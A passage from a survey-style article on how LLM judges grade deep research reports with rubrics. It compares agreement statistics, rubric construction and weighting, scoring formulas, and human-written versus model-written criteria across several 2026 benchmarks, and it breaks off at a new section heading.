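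Before the experts began, the researchers decided to call the judge adequate only if the experts' agreement on whether an answer stated a claim reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80. It reached 0.53, so they drew no conclusion about adequacy. That decision makes the study more credible, since the company had a clear interest in endorsing a judge that favoured its product. However, the judge, Sonnet 5, had also graded the trial answers that helped decide which answer keys to flag and which of the experts' edits to accept, so the final keys may suit it unusually well. The task was also much narrower than grading a whole report.

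Arnal and colleagues object more generally to treating a judge as more representative than a single expert. They argue that differences between experts contain useful information, which a judge with one consistent opinion loses. This loss matters more for business strategy, where two competent consultants can reasonably prefer different plans, than for checking whether an answer states a particular fact.

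*Judge's Verdict* offers a more modest test. It adds the judge to a group of three human raters and calculates how far its agreement with them lies from the human average:

z = (judge's average kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

A z near zero means that the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. This supports using the judge in place of one of the people, but doesn't show that it is better. A standard deviation based on three people is also imprecise.

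To show that an automatic judge is better than experts, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from expert opinion. They can deliberately write texts of different quality, as JudgmentBench did before comparing ways of collecting attorneys' ratings, or plant errors, as DeepFact did. DeepFact's specialists missed so many of the planted errors when working alone that outperforming a single expert may not be very hard on some tasks.

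## How fine-grained rubrics are built and turned into scores

A fine-grained rubric replaces one broad judgment with many narrow ones. Two careful graders might give the same report on social media a 6 and an 8 because one cares more about breadth and the other about evidence. They should agree more easily on whether the report covers at least five areas of society. The rubric's writer decides which points matter and how much, so graders don't have to make those choices themselves.

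*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents an open-source program for rubric grading, adds two practical reasons for using separate criteria. Separate criteria make it less likely that one strong quality, such as polished prose, raises the marks for everything else. They also let researchers measure agreement on each criterion and find the ones that graders interpret differently.

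But narrow questions don't guarantee that graders agree. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade deep research reports on 65 questions about AI research. The questions came with 931 weighted criteria, each marked as met or not met. The table shows the average share of the available weight that each system earned.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
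|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The judges ranked the systems in the same order, but their scores for the same reports differed by 4 to 15 points out of 100. They gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria (kappa 0.53). Even a short criterion can leave a lot to the grader's judgment. The judges disagreed on about 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about lists of items or depth.

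### Types of rubric

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail in rubrics. A holistic rubric leads to one overall judgment. An analytic rubric has several dimensions, each with its own graded score. An atomic rubric lists minimal statements, each either true or false of the text.

*SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for literature surveys, uses an analytic rubric. One dimension for the outline of a computer science survey is "critical insight", which covers open problems and future directions. In the paper's worked example, an outline scores 4.2 out of 5 on this dimension, which has a weight of 0.60, so it contributes 0.60 × 4.2 = 2.52 points to a total out of five. An atomic version might instead check whether the outline has a section on open problems, and whether that section draws on the limitations of more than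 one method.

Rubrics also differ in scope. A general rubric can be reused for every question, but it can only require "good coverage" without specifying what an answer should cover. A rubric for one question can list the laws, studies or counterarguments that a good answer needs. However, someone has to write a new rubric for each question, and a mistake in it affects the scores of all systems that answer that question.

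### How experts wrote ResearchRubrics

The most thoroughly documented rubrics for deep research reports are in *ResearchRubrics*, by Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at the data company Scale AI. The benchmark has 101 research requests, on subjects from history to consumer advice, and 2,593 criteria, or about 26 per request. People wrote all the criteria without drafts from a language model. The project took more than 2,800 hours, over an hour per criterion.

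Each request and its rubric passed through three people:

1. One expert drafted the request and the criteria.
2. Another reviewed them and sent them back for revision until both were satisfied.
3. A third reviewed the result independently and made the final changes.

In one example, each revision of a criterion leaves the grader with less to decide. The first version asks whether the report talks about "different stuff like politics". After the second expert's review, the criterion requires the report to identify a few key areas where social media has an impact. The final version requires at least five areas of society and lists examples, such as mental health, relationships and the economy.

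"Expert" here means someone with a strong science or engineering background who is skilled at designing tasks. The experts worked only on subjects they knew but weren't necessarily specialists in them, so their criteria may miss omissions that only a specialist would notice.

The criteria cover explicit requests, unstated expectations, synthesis of sources, use of references, clarity and adherence to instructions. Each has a weight between −5 and +5, which Sharma and colleagues tie to verbal descriptions:

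| Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +4 or +5 | Mandatory: without this, the report is fundamentally flawed |
| +1 to +3 | Optional: from a nice extra to an important strength |
| −1 to −3 | From a minor flaw to a significant error |
| −4 or −5 | An error that makes the report harmful or invalidates its reasoning |

Negative criteria describe faults, so a report "satisfies" one by having the fault. If a rubric has only positive criteria, systems have no incentive to leave anything out, and a report could earn every point for coverage despite containing invented facts, long digressions or dangerous advice.

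### Criteria from expert texts and from models

People can write criteria by hand on a larger scale, but it takes a lot of work. Chen, Han and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations.

It is cheaper to extract criteria from texts that experts have already written. ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, takes them from published survey articles, and another project turned court judgments into lists of points to check. ExpertLongBench extracts a checklist from both the model's answer and an expert's reference answer, then compares the two. Criteria extracted this way are based on professional work, but they give no credit for a valid argument that the expert left out.

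A language model can also write the criteria from the question alone. Sharma and colleagues object that this becomes circular when models write the rubric, answer the question and grade the answer. Having people check a model's draft rubric may not fully solve this, for the same reason as with the drafted scores in AEOLLM-2.

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much model-written rubrics miss. They had GLM-4.7-Flash write criteria for HealthBench and RubricBench questions that already had expert rubrics. The model's criteria covered between 41% and 57% of the experts' criteria, depending on the method used to write them and on which model compared the two lists. Building the rubric as a tree, from broad topics down to single checks, gave the best coverage.

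The tree's advantage was small, however. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the comparing model, the tree covered 57.4% of the expert criteria, against an average of 56.8% when the generator wrote flat lists with the same number of calls. Switching the comparing model to Llama 3.1 405B lowered the tree's coverage to 43.9%. The estimate therefore depends more on which model compares the criteria than on how the generator organises them. GLM-4.7-Flash is also a small model, and a stronger one might miss fewer criteria.

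### From verdicts to a score

The ResearchRubrics judge marks each criterion satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and mᵢ the mark, then

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ)

The denominator includes only the positive weights, so a report that meets every positive criterion and no negative ones scores 1. A partly satisfied criterion earns half its weight in ternary grading but counts as unsatisfied in binary grading. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the grading with three criteria for a report on whether social media has done more good or harm.

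| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Ternary | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers at least five areas of society | +5 | Satisfied | +5 | +5 |
| Mentions policy or regulation in at least one area | +3 | Not satisfied | 0 | 0 |
| Makes blanket claims without citations | −4 | Partially satisfied | −2 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 3 | 5 |
| Score (sum divided by 8) | | | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The same report scores 0.375 or 0.625 depending only on how "partially" is scored. Sharma and colleagues' description of binary grading as a measure of strict compliance holds only for positive criteria. Binary grading is more lenient on negative criteria, because a report that partly commits a fault loses no points.

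Over the whole benchmark, the loss of partial credit for merits outweighed this effect. Gemini's system scored 0.677 with ternary grading and 0.615 with binary grading, OpenAI's 0.664 and 0.597, and Perplexity's 0.566 and 0.487, so their ranking was the same under both. All three systems are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

With this formula, a report with serious faults and few merits can score below zero. Autorubric uses nearly the same formula but raises negative results to 0, which hides differences among very bad reports.

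The formula also lets strengths compensate for any failure. A report can miss a mandatory criterion worth 5 points and make up for it with two optional ones worth 3 and 2. If the positive weights in a rubric add up to 60, an error rated −5, which by definition may invalidate the whole report, lowers the score by only about 8 points out of 100. Making such an error decisive requires an extra rule, such as a cap on the score. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a sound report that lacks polish.

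Long reports tend to score higher. Reports averaged about 7,500 words for Gemini, 6,300 for OpenAI and 1,800 for Perplexity. Among reports from the same system, length correlated with the ternary score at about 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini and OpenAI. Longer reports have room to meet more criteria, so they probably deserve some of their higher scores, but the data don't show how much of the effect comes from useful content and how much from a judge's preference for length.

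### Agreement under binary and ternary grading

Sharma and colleagues compared nine experts' grades for 303 reports with grades from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Macro-F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 for binary grading and between 0.53 and 0.57 for ternary grading, which allows partial credit. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good reports from bad ones.

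That conclusion goes too far. A high macro-F1 is harder to reach with three labels than with two. On evenly distributed labels, random guessing would get about 0.33 with three and 0.50 with two. The binary verdicts also came from merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" after the grading, which removed every disagreement between those two labels without either grader changing a verdict. The experiment doesn't show whether people and judges would agree more if they chose between yes and no from the start.

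A better reason to avoid partial credit is that "partially" can mean many things. If a criterion requires a report to cover five areas of society, a report that covers four and a report that covers one might both receive half the points. Splitting the criterion into several yes-or-no checks would give them different scores but make the rubric longer. *LifeSearch* (2026), another benchmark for deep research, allows only pass or fail and specifies which facts, sources and dates are acceptable for each criterion.

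### How detailed a criterion should be

Sharma and colleagues tested whether more detail makes a criterion clearer, first by removing the examples in brackets from their criteria and then by having a language model expand the criteria. The table shows the judge's agreement with the experts under binary grading, measured by macro-F1.

| Reports from | Examples removed | Original criteria | Expanded by a model |
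|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Short examples raised agreement by one to three points, while automatic expansion lowered it by about 20 points, almost to the level of guessing. Ternary grading showed the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues infer that automatic expansion can't replace expert work, a conclusion that benefits their company, which sells human-made data.

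A simpler explanation is that the expansion may have changed what the criteria required. The prompt called for a single sentence of about 100 words per criterion, with new examples, boundary conditions and "any information that may be missing". A requirement to mention one relevant law could easily become a requirement to mention one, explain it and say when it applies. If the experts' verdicts still referred to the original criteria, as seems likely, the judge and the experts were applying different criteria. The result is therefore weak evidence that judges can't handle long criteria, though it is good evidence that a rewrite can change what a criterion requires.

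### Setting the weights

Equal weights are the simplest choice, but they can give a wrong answer a higher score than a correct one. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give the example of a question about the capital of France. Suppose the rubric has one criterion each for the correct answer, a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, a plain "Paris" scores 1/3, and a wrong answer with the heading and closing scores 2/3. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because a report can earn credit several times for the same recommendation.

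Their solution is to have a language model compare the criteria two at a time:

1. The model says which of two criteria matters more for this question. It sees each pair in both orders, and if its answers conflict, the pair counts as equal.
2. A table records each result as a ratio. If the chosen ratio is 3, the more important criterion should have three times the weight of the other.
3. The program calculates the weights that best fit all these ratios (the principal eigenvector of the table).
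4. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model repeats them with its earlier reasons in view.

In the Paris example, a ratio of 3 gives correctness a weight of 0.6 and each of the two style criteria, judged equally important, a weight of 0.2. The correct answer then wins by 0.6 to 0.4. A ratio of 2 would produce a tie.

Compared with equal weights, this method raised agreement with preference labels from 77.1% to 79.5% on RubricBench and from 58.3% to 61.2% on ResearchQA. Having the model assign a number to each criterion raised agreement by less than a point on either benchmark. GPT-4.1 set the weights and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite checked the criteria. The reported gains may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the ratio separately for each benchmark. A rubric with 26 criteria requires 650 comparisons, but only once per question.

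Qian and colleagues found even less benefit from refined weighting. They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and tried three other ways of combining them, which changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +0.3 points. Their baseline already used model-assigned weights from 1 to 5, so the comparison wasn't with equal weights. Together, the two studies suggest that avoiding grossly wrong weights is worth some effort, but that refining them matters less than having the right criteria.

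### One criterion per call or many

The ResearchRubrics judge grades one criterion at a time. Each prompt contains the full report and the criterion, along with its category and weight. The judge returns a verdict with its reasoning, quotations from the report and a list of missing elements. Including the weight may help with negative criteria, where "satisfied" counts against the report.

Autorubric also makes a separate call for each criterion by default, so the verdict on one can't influence the next. This is expensive for long reports. Gemini's average about 12,000 tokens, so grading one against 26 criteria means processing more than 300,000 tokens. Storing the repeated part of the prompt reduces the price. Grading all criteria in one call is much cheaper, but the judge then has to assess many criteria at once.

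### Quotations as evidence

A judge can claim to have found something that isn't in the report. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, try to prevent this with a system called RULERS:

1. A language model turns a human rubric into a checklist of about 20 items. The program then locks the checklist, so that every text faces exactly the same one.
2. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supplies quotations with the numbers of the sentences they come from.
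3. A program checks that each quotation really occurs in the cited sentence.
4. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts with human scores, converts the marks to the human scale.

This catches invented quotations, but a real quotation may still fail to support the verdict. Some criteria also can't be supported by quoting a single sentence, so Hong and colleagues accept a paragraph as evidence for the development of an argument, and a short diagnosis with several passages for overall flow. When no short quotation can establish a criterion, the judge lowers its confidence or flags the text for human review. Omissions are especially hard to support with quotations, since a judge can't quote a discussion of side effects that a medical report wrongly left out.

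The measured benefit of the quotations is modest. Hong and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, removing the evidence step lowered kappa from 0.71 to 0.68 on student essays, from 0.61 to 0.56 on short texts generated from data, and by about 0.02 on both summaries and essays by learners of English. Kappa fell in all four cases, but each drop is small relative to its statistical uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and the texts are much shorter than research reports, where the right passage is harder to find and checkable quotations might help more. Even if quotations don't improve the score, they help a person check a verdict more quickly.

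### Permission to abstain

When a text doesn't contain enough information to judge a criterion, Autorubric lets the judge answer "cannot assess". The user decides in advance whether to skip that criterion, give it zero, give it partial credit or treat it as failed.

This choice can change the score a lot. In the social media example, suppose the judge can't assess the criterion about regulation. If it counts as zero, the ternary score stays at 3/8, or 0.375. If the program skips it, the denominator drops by 3 points and the score rises to 3/5, or 0.60. Skipping is reasonable when the problem lies with the criterion, for example if it refers to an attachment that the judge can't open, but it is risky when the report is vague, because a system could then raise its score by being hard to assess. Benchmarks that allow abstention should therefore publish how often the judge abstained for each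 system.

### Criteria drift

All these choices assume that whoever writes a rubric knows in advance what matters. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often work this out only while grading. They gave nine industry practitioners a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria and then compares automatic checks with the user's own grades. The practitioners used it to judge how well a language model had extracted names and other entities from 100 tweets.

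The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two people at first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most of the entities were.

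If this happens with lists of names from tweets, it is very likely to happen with research reports, which can go wrong in many more ways. An expert might write 26 criteria about a report's content and only later notice that one system's report mentions its main uncertainty only in a footnote. That report would still get full marks under a fixed rubric. The three-person procedure behind ResearchRubrics reduces vague wording, but it doesn't include grading reports and then revising the criteria.

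Revising a rubric can make it worse. The practitioners who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have recognised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do. When Qian and colleagues revised criteria automatically and selected them only for how well they separated sample answers and how consistently judges applied them, about 18% of the selected revisions didn't fit the task.

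A sensible compromise is for experts to grade a varied set of pilot reports, revise the rubric until they stop finding new problems, and then lock it before grading different reports. If a serious new fault appears later, the experts can add a criterion, but they would have to regrade the earlier reports to keep the scores comparable.

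## Experiments that add a rubric or change who wrote it

Most experiments that change the rubric while keeping the same judge and texts use short answers, but two use deep research reports.

### General criteria and guidance for one question

For DEER, Han and colleagues collected two expert ratings for each of 45 reports. Five LLM judges then graded the reports in four ways, with one more component each time:

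1. A plain request for an overall judgment.
2. Broad dimensions, such as analytical soundness and structural coherence.
3. The 101 fine-grained items, which are the same for every report.
4. Expert guidance, which lists what a good report on the particular question should contain.

The table shows averages over the five judges, except for the last column, which measures how well the judges agreed with each other.

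| | Pearson correlation with experts | Pairwise agreement with experts | Krippendorff's alpha among judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Dimensions added | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
| 101 items added | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
| Expert guidance added | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |

The guidance produced nearly all of the rise in correlation and all of the rise in agreement among the judges. The broad dimensions raised pairwise agreement by about as much as the guidance did, perhaps because a single overall score leaves many reports tied. Splitting the dimensions into 101 items produced no further measurable improvement.

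Once the judges had dimensions, they agreed less with each other but slightly more with the experts. One possible reason is that alpha counts differences in how high the judges score, so it falls if one judge becomes stricter and another more lenient, even if both rank the reports better than before.

Each point in the guidance is a concrete statement that a judge can check against the report, so the guidance is itself a kind of question-specific rubric. The experiment therefore suggests that a judge gains little from a detailed description of good reports in general and more from knowing what the particular report should say. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly found that human-written rubrics for individual questions helped judges more than coarser rubrics or none.

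With 45 reports, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from about 0.56 to 0.84. The comparison between steps is more reliable than this interval suggests, because every step used the same reports. A bigger concern is that DEER's tasks are adapted from exam questions with known answers. Guidance is probably easier to write for these than for questions on which experts disagree.

### The same verdicts with a different formula

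*DRBench Pro* keeps the criteria fixed and changes only how it turns the verdicts into a score. Its criteria come from a tree of linked Wikipedia articles, and a report meets each one by covering a particular link. Each question has about 300 criteria in ten branches, one for each direction of research.

A simple count can give the same score to reports that cover a subject very differently. Suppose one branch has 40 criteria and another has 10. Report A meets 20 criteria in the large branch and none in the small one, while report B meets 15 in the large branch and 5 in the small one. Both meet 20 of the 50. If the branches have equal weight, A scores 25% and B scores 44%.

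The benchmark's own formula computes two scores from the tree. Breadth gives every branch equal weight. Depth rewards a report for following a chain of related topics and reduces the credit for later links if an earlier one is missing. The overall score is

overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

so a report can't fully make up for poor breadth with great depth.

Three experts rated 72 reports, six on each of 12 questions. The table shows how well three ways of adding up the same verdicts matched their ratings of overall quality.

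| Scoring method | Average Spearman correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 0.60 |
| Coverage balanced across the levels of the tree | 0.72 |
| Full formula | 0.83 |

This effect is much larger than the one Qian and colleagues found when they tried different ways of combining verdicts. This is probably because DRBench Pro has hundreds of related criteria, so a simple count lets the largest branches dominate. A rubric with 20 carefully chosen items is less affected.

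The size of the gain is uncertain, because each correlation is based on only six reports. The experts rated breadth and depth alongside overall quality, which may have drawn their attention to the qualities the formula measures.

### Human rubrics and self-written rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can write their own criteria. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, mostly to ordinary chat, coding and science questions, and few of the answers resemble a research report.

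The researchers deliberately kept pairs that tend to mislead a judge. In many of them, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. People then wrote a rubric for each question, usually with four to six yes-or-no criteria. These writers didn't see the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the preferred one.

Each judge chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself and with the human rubric.

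| Judge | No rubric | Self-written | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human-written rubrics improved the judges' results by 22 to 28 points more than rubrics the judges wrote themselves, and the gap was about 27 points for most judges. Self-written rubrics added 19 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 but fewer than seven for every other judge.

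These gains are probably larger than they would be on a random sample of pairs, where judges would start from a higher accuracy and have less room to improve. Without a rubric, the judges scored near 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing, which shows how strongly the selection favored pairs they get wrong.

### What self-written rubrics miss

Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria from five automatic methods with criteria written by humans. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of what they added matched nothing in the human rubrics. The researchers call these criteria hallucinations. That seems too harsh, because a criterion can be sensible even if the human rubric doesn't include it.

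The omissions are a more serious problem, especially when a good answer has to question the request. In one example, a user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the calculation, so it favours an answer that assumes 3%. In another example, a user wants code that converts every possible database query to another format. The human-written rubric requires the answer to say this isn't realistic, while the model's rubric checks for programming tools the user never mentioned. A research question with a false premise could easily cause the same failure.

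The effect was largest on safety questions, where the right answer may be a refusal. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, one method's accuracy on these questions was 25% with self-written criteria and 91% with human-written ones.

Even with human rubrics, no judge scored much above 85%. Some of the remaining errors came from judges that found a fault and then ignored it. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide this, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. Another error occurred when both answers met every criterion and the judge added a new one to break the tie.

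### When a rubric lowers accuracy

Self-written rubrics can also make a model a considerably worse judge. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had two old models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, write rubrics and then use them to judge answers from JudgeBench and PPE. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers to difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, and PPE contains pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared.

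| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined automatically | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

A rubric written from the question alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in all four tests. Two of the results are below 50%, but this may be because generic criteria left many pairs tied, rather than because the rubrics favoured the worse answer.

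Showing the model sample answers repaired most of the damage, but only GPT-4o on JudgeBench did clearly better than with no rubric. The refinement then takes these steps:

1. Split any criterion that more than two of the eight sample answers meet, since it doesn't distinguish them well.
2. Remove criteria that overlap with others or favour a weaker model's answers.
3. Reduce the influence of criteria that usually give the same verdict.

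Another possible explanation for the large gain on JudgeBench is that, on questions with a correct answer, the sample answers revealed the solution, which GPT-4o could then write into the rubric. Half the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. When all the samples came from GPT-4o itself, accuracy after refinement was 62.3% instead of 73.3%. That is still better than no rubric, but a method that depends on a stronger model's answers is less useful for grading the strongest models.

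Shen and colleagues also provide a formula that helps explain why adding criteria often doesn't help. Suppose a rubric has m criteria with equal weights. Each favours the better answer by μ on average, with random variation σ, and the errors of any two criteria have a correlation of ρ. Their result then simplifies to

chance of choosing the wrong answer ≤ e^(−S/2), where S = mμ² / (σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ))

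If μ equals σ and ρ is 0.5, S is 1 for one criterion, 1.67 for five and 1.90 for 20, and it cannot exceed 2. If ρ is 0.1, 20 criteria give an S of 6.9. Using ten versions of "is the answer clear and complete?" is therefore little better than using one. The formula also assumes that every criterion favours the better answer on average, which was not true in the interest-rate example.

In RubricBench, sampling 32 self-written rubrics instead of four lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%, but Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two human-written criteria to 85.3% with eight. Even two human-written criteria were much better than a full self-written rubric.

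### Learning criteria from preferences

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, argue that models write poor rubrics because they describe good answers in general, when a judge needs criteria that separate two similar answers. Their method, SVR, learns such criteria from 36,591 pairs of answers with known preferences:

1. A language model looks at each pair and suggests criteria that distinguish the better answer from the worse one. The program merges these into a bank of about 1,000 criteria.
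2. A judge applies criteria to the pairs. A criterion contributes +1 if only answer A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if they get the same verdict. The judge's preference on that criterion adds or subtracts another 0.25.
3. The program learns a general weight for each criterion, and a selector that decides which criteria suit a given question.
4. It finds pairs that it still gets wrong or barely gets right. A language model writes new, plausible but worse answers for these questions, and the program looks for criteria that expose their faults.
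5. It removes criteria that are redundant or contribute little, and repeats the process for three rounds.

For a new question, SVR chooses six criteria before it sees the answers. The score for a pair is

F = Σ αᵢwᵢzᵢ

where αᵢ is the criterion's relevance to the question, wᵢ its general weight and zᵢ the result of the comparison. Answer A wins if F is positive. Suppose three criteria have combined weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their results are +1.25, −0.25 and −1.25. Then F is 0.75 − 0.075 − 0.125 = 0.55, so A wins.

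With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, SVR reached 82.8% on RubricBench. The same judge scored 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1% with human-written ones. Four other judges scored between 77% and 82% with the learned criteria.

This nearly closes the gap, but it replaces human rubrics with a large set of human preferences from HelpSteer3, which is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared text with the test, but the test pairs may still resemble the remaining examples more than pairs from a new kind of task would. SVR also scored lower than human rubrics on safety questions, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

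SVR's learned weights mattered more than any other component the researchers tested. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3% when the six selected criteria counted equally, and to 73.5% when the model described good answers in general instead of comparing the two answers. A team that copied SVR's criteria without its weights would therefore lose most of the benefit.

SVR and the human rubrics also made different mistakes. Each was right while the other was wrong on about 13% of all pairs, and both were wrong on only 3.7%. If wrong labels were the main reason that human rubrics stop near 85%, both methods should usually fail on the same pairs. Pairs on which people had only a slight preference could still explain some of the errors.

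RubricRAG shows a model existing rubrics for similar questions before the model writes its own. This brought the model's criteria closer to human ones and helped judges choose better answers, although its rubrics still fell short of those that people write.

### Which model wrote the rubric

Who writes the rubric can also affect how systems compare. Claude Opus 4.8 built the original DRBench Pro, on which Claude Opus 5 came first. To check for favouritism, the researchers rebuilt part of the benchmark with Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, and tested four systems on ten questions.

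| System | Built by Claude | Built by Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8% | 40.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7% | 34.2% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.1% | 25.8% |

The order stayed the same, but Claude's lead over Grok fell from 5.6 to 2.6 points. This is consistent with a model gaining some advantage when a related model writes the rubric, but it doesn't prove it, because Kimi also wrote new questions and there were only ten. The overall drop in scores shows that a coverage score means little without its rubric.

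GER-Eval, by Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), also studied models that write and apply their own rubrics. According to the rubric survey by Chen and colleagues, GER-Eval found that the rubrics were consistent within one model but differed between models. Repeating an evaluation with the same model may therefore make that model's standard look more objective than it is.

### Finding faults before grading

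*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes nine ways a rubric can fail, together called RIFT. A criterion may use subjective terms, combine several requirements or ask for a fact check without giving the facts. The rubric as a whole may omit a requirement, count one twice or give too much weight to minor points. It may also be too rigid, measure the wrong thing or be easy to exploit.

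Researchers planted faults in 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed 540 rubrics and had to name the fault in each or say that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. It recognised only 18% of the intact rubrics as sound, so asking a model to find faults may produce many false alarms.

A statistical program named the faults more accurately than Claude did, at 75.0%. The comparison is unfair, though, because the program had measurements of how each rubric had changed from its original version, while Claude had only the altered rubric.

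The researchers also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics give more weight to less essential criteria. GPT-5.5 judged which criteria were essential, by simulating a panel of five experts. The finding therefore shows that GPT-5.5's judgments of importance differed from those of the human experts, and GPT-5.5's may have been wrong.

Another way to find weak criteria is to try them on real reports. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had language models write 14,450 criteria for 104 financial questions, based on ten reports per question. They kept a criterion only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on whether each of the ten reports met it, and if at least one report passed and at least one failed. This left 18% of the criteria.

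Only 25.5% of the criteria passed the test of complete agreement, but this figure makes them look worse than they are. If verdicts on different reports are independent, unanimity on 87% of individual reports is enough to produce it. The test also doesn't measure whether a criterion is important, and a vital but difficult criterion is more likely to fail.

Of the 1,087 criteria that passed this test but didn't distinguish the reports, 1,056 were met by every report. Luan and colleagues note that removing the uninformative criteria widened the gap between the best and worst systems from 26 to 36 points without changing the ranking. The ranking couldn't change, because a criterion on which every system gets the same mark doesn't affect their order. The wider gap makes the results easier to read but not more accurate.

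### When a rubric is worth using

Whether a rubric helps depends partly on how well the judge does without one. On three general benchmarks, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% with no rubric, 78.5% with generic rubrics it wrote itself and 87.2% with the learned rubrics from SVR. The judge already did well on these pairs without a rubric, so the generic criteria made it worse and the learned ones added almost nothing.

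The effect of self-written rubrics also varies with the test set-up. In RubricBench, they raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 40.2% to 46.7%. When Sun and colleagues tested the same model on the same pairs, the rubrics lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 51.8%. The results differed mainly in the accuracy without a rubric, so a weak prompt for that baseline can make a rubric look more useful than it is.

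The judge must also be able to apply the criteria. Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues, in *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, compared a simple prompt with a list of eight weighted criteria for grading short sentences about oil and gas drilling. The detailed prompt helped models with at least 70 billion parameters but amplified the errors of smaller ones, which struggled with numbers and technical terms. One criterion, whether the sentence describes the right main operation, carried half the weight, so a judge that misapplies it gets half the score wrong, whereas the same mistake might only slightly affect its overall impression. The sentences were far shorter than a report, so the model size at which detailed criteria start to help may differ for long texts.

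For long reports, a rubric is most useful when it gives a capable judge knowledge it would otherwise lack, such as the points an expert expects or the false premise in a question. A general list of good qualities is less likely to improve the grades, though it may make them easier to explain. If the criteria are wrong or miss what matters, the judge may do better without them, as the drop on survey content in LongJudgeBench suggests. Anyone who writes a rubric can test it by having the judge grade a few dozen expert-rated reports with and without it.

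## Tests of whether a judge can check one criterion

Even well-chosen criteria only help if the judge applies them correctly, which researchers test one criterion at a time.

### RuVerBench

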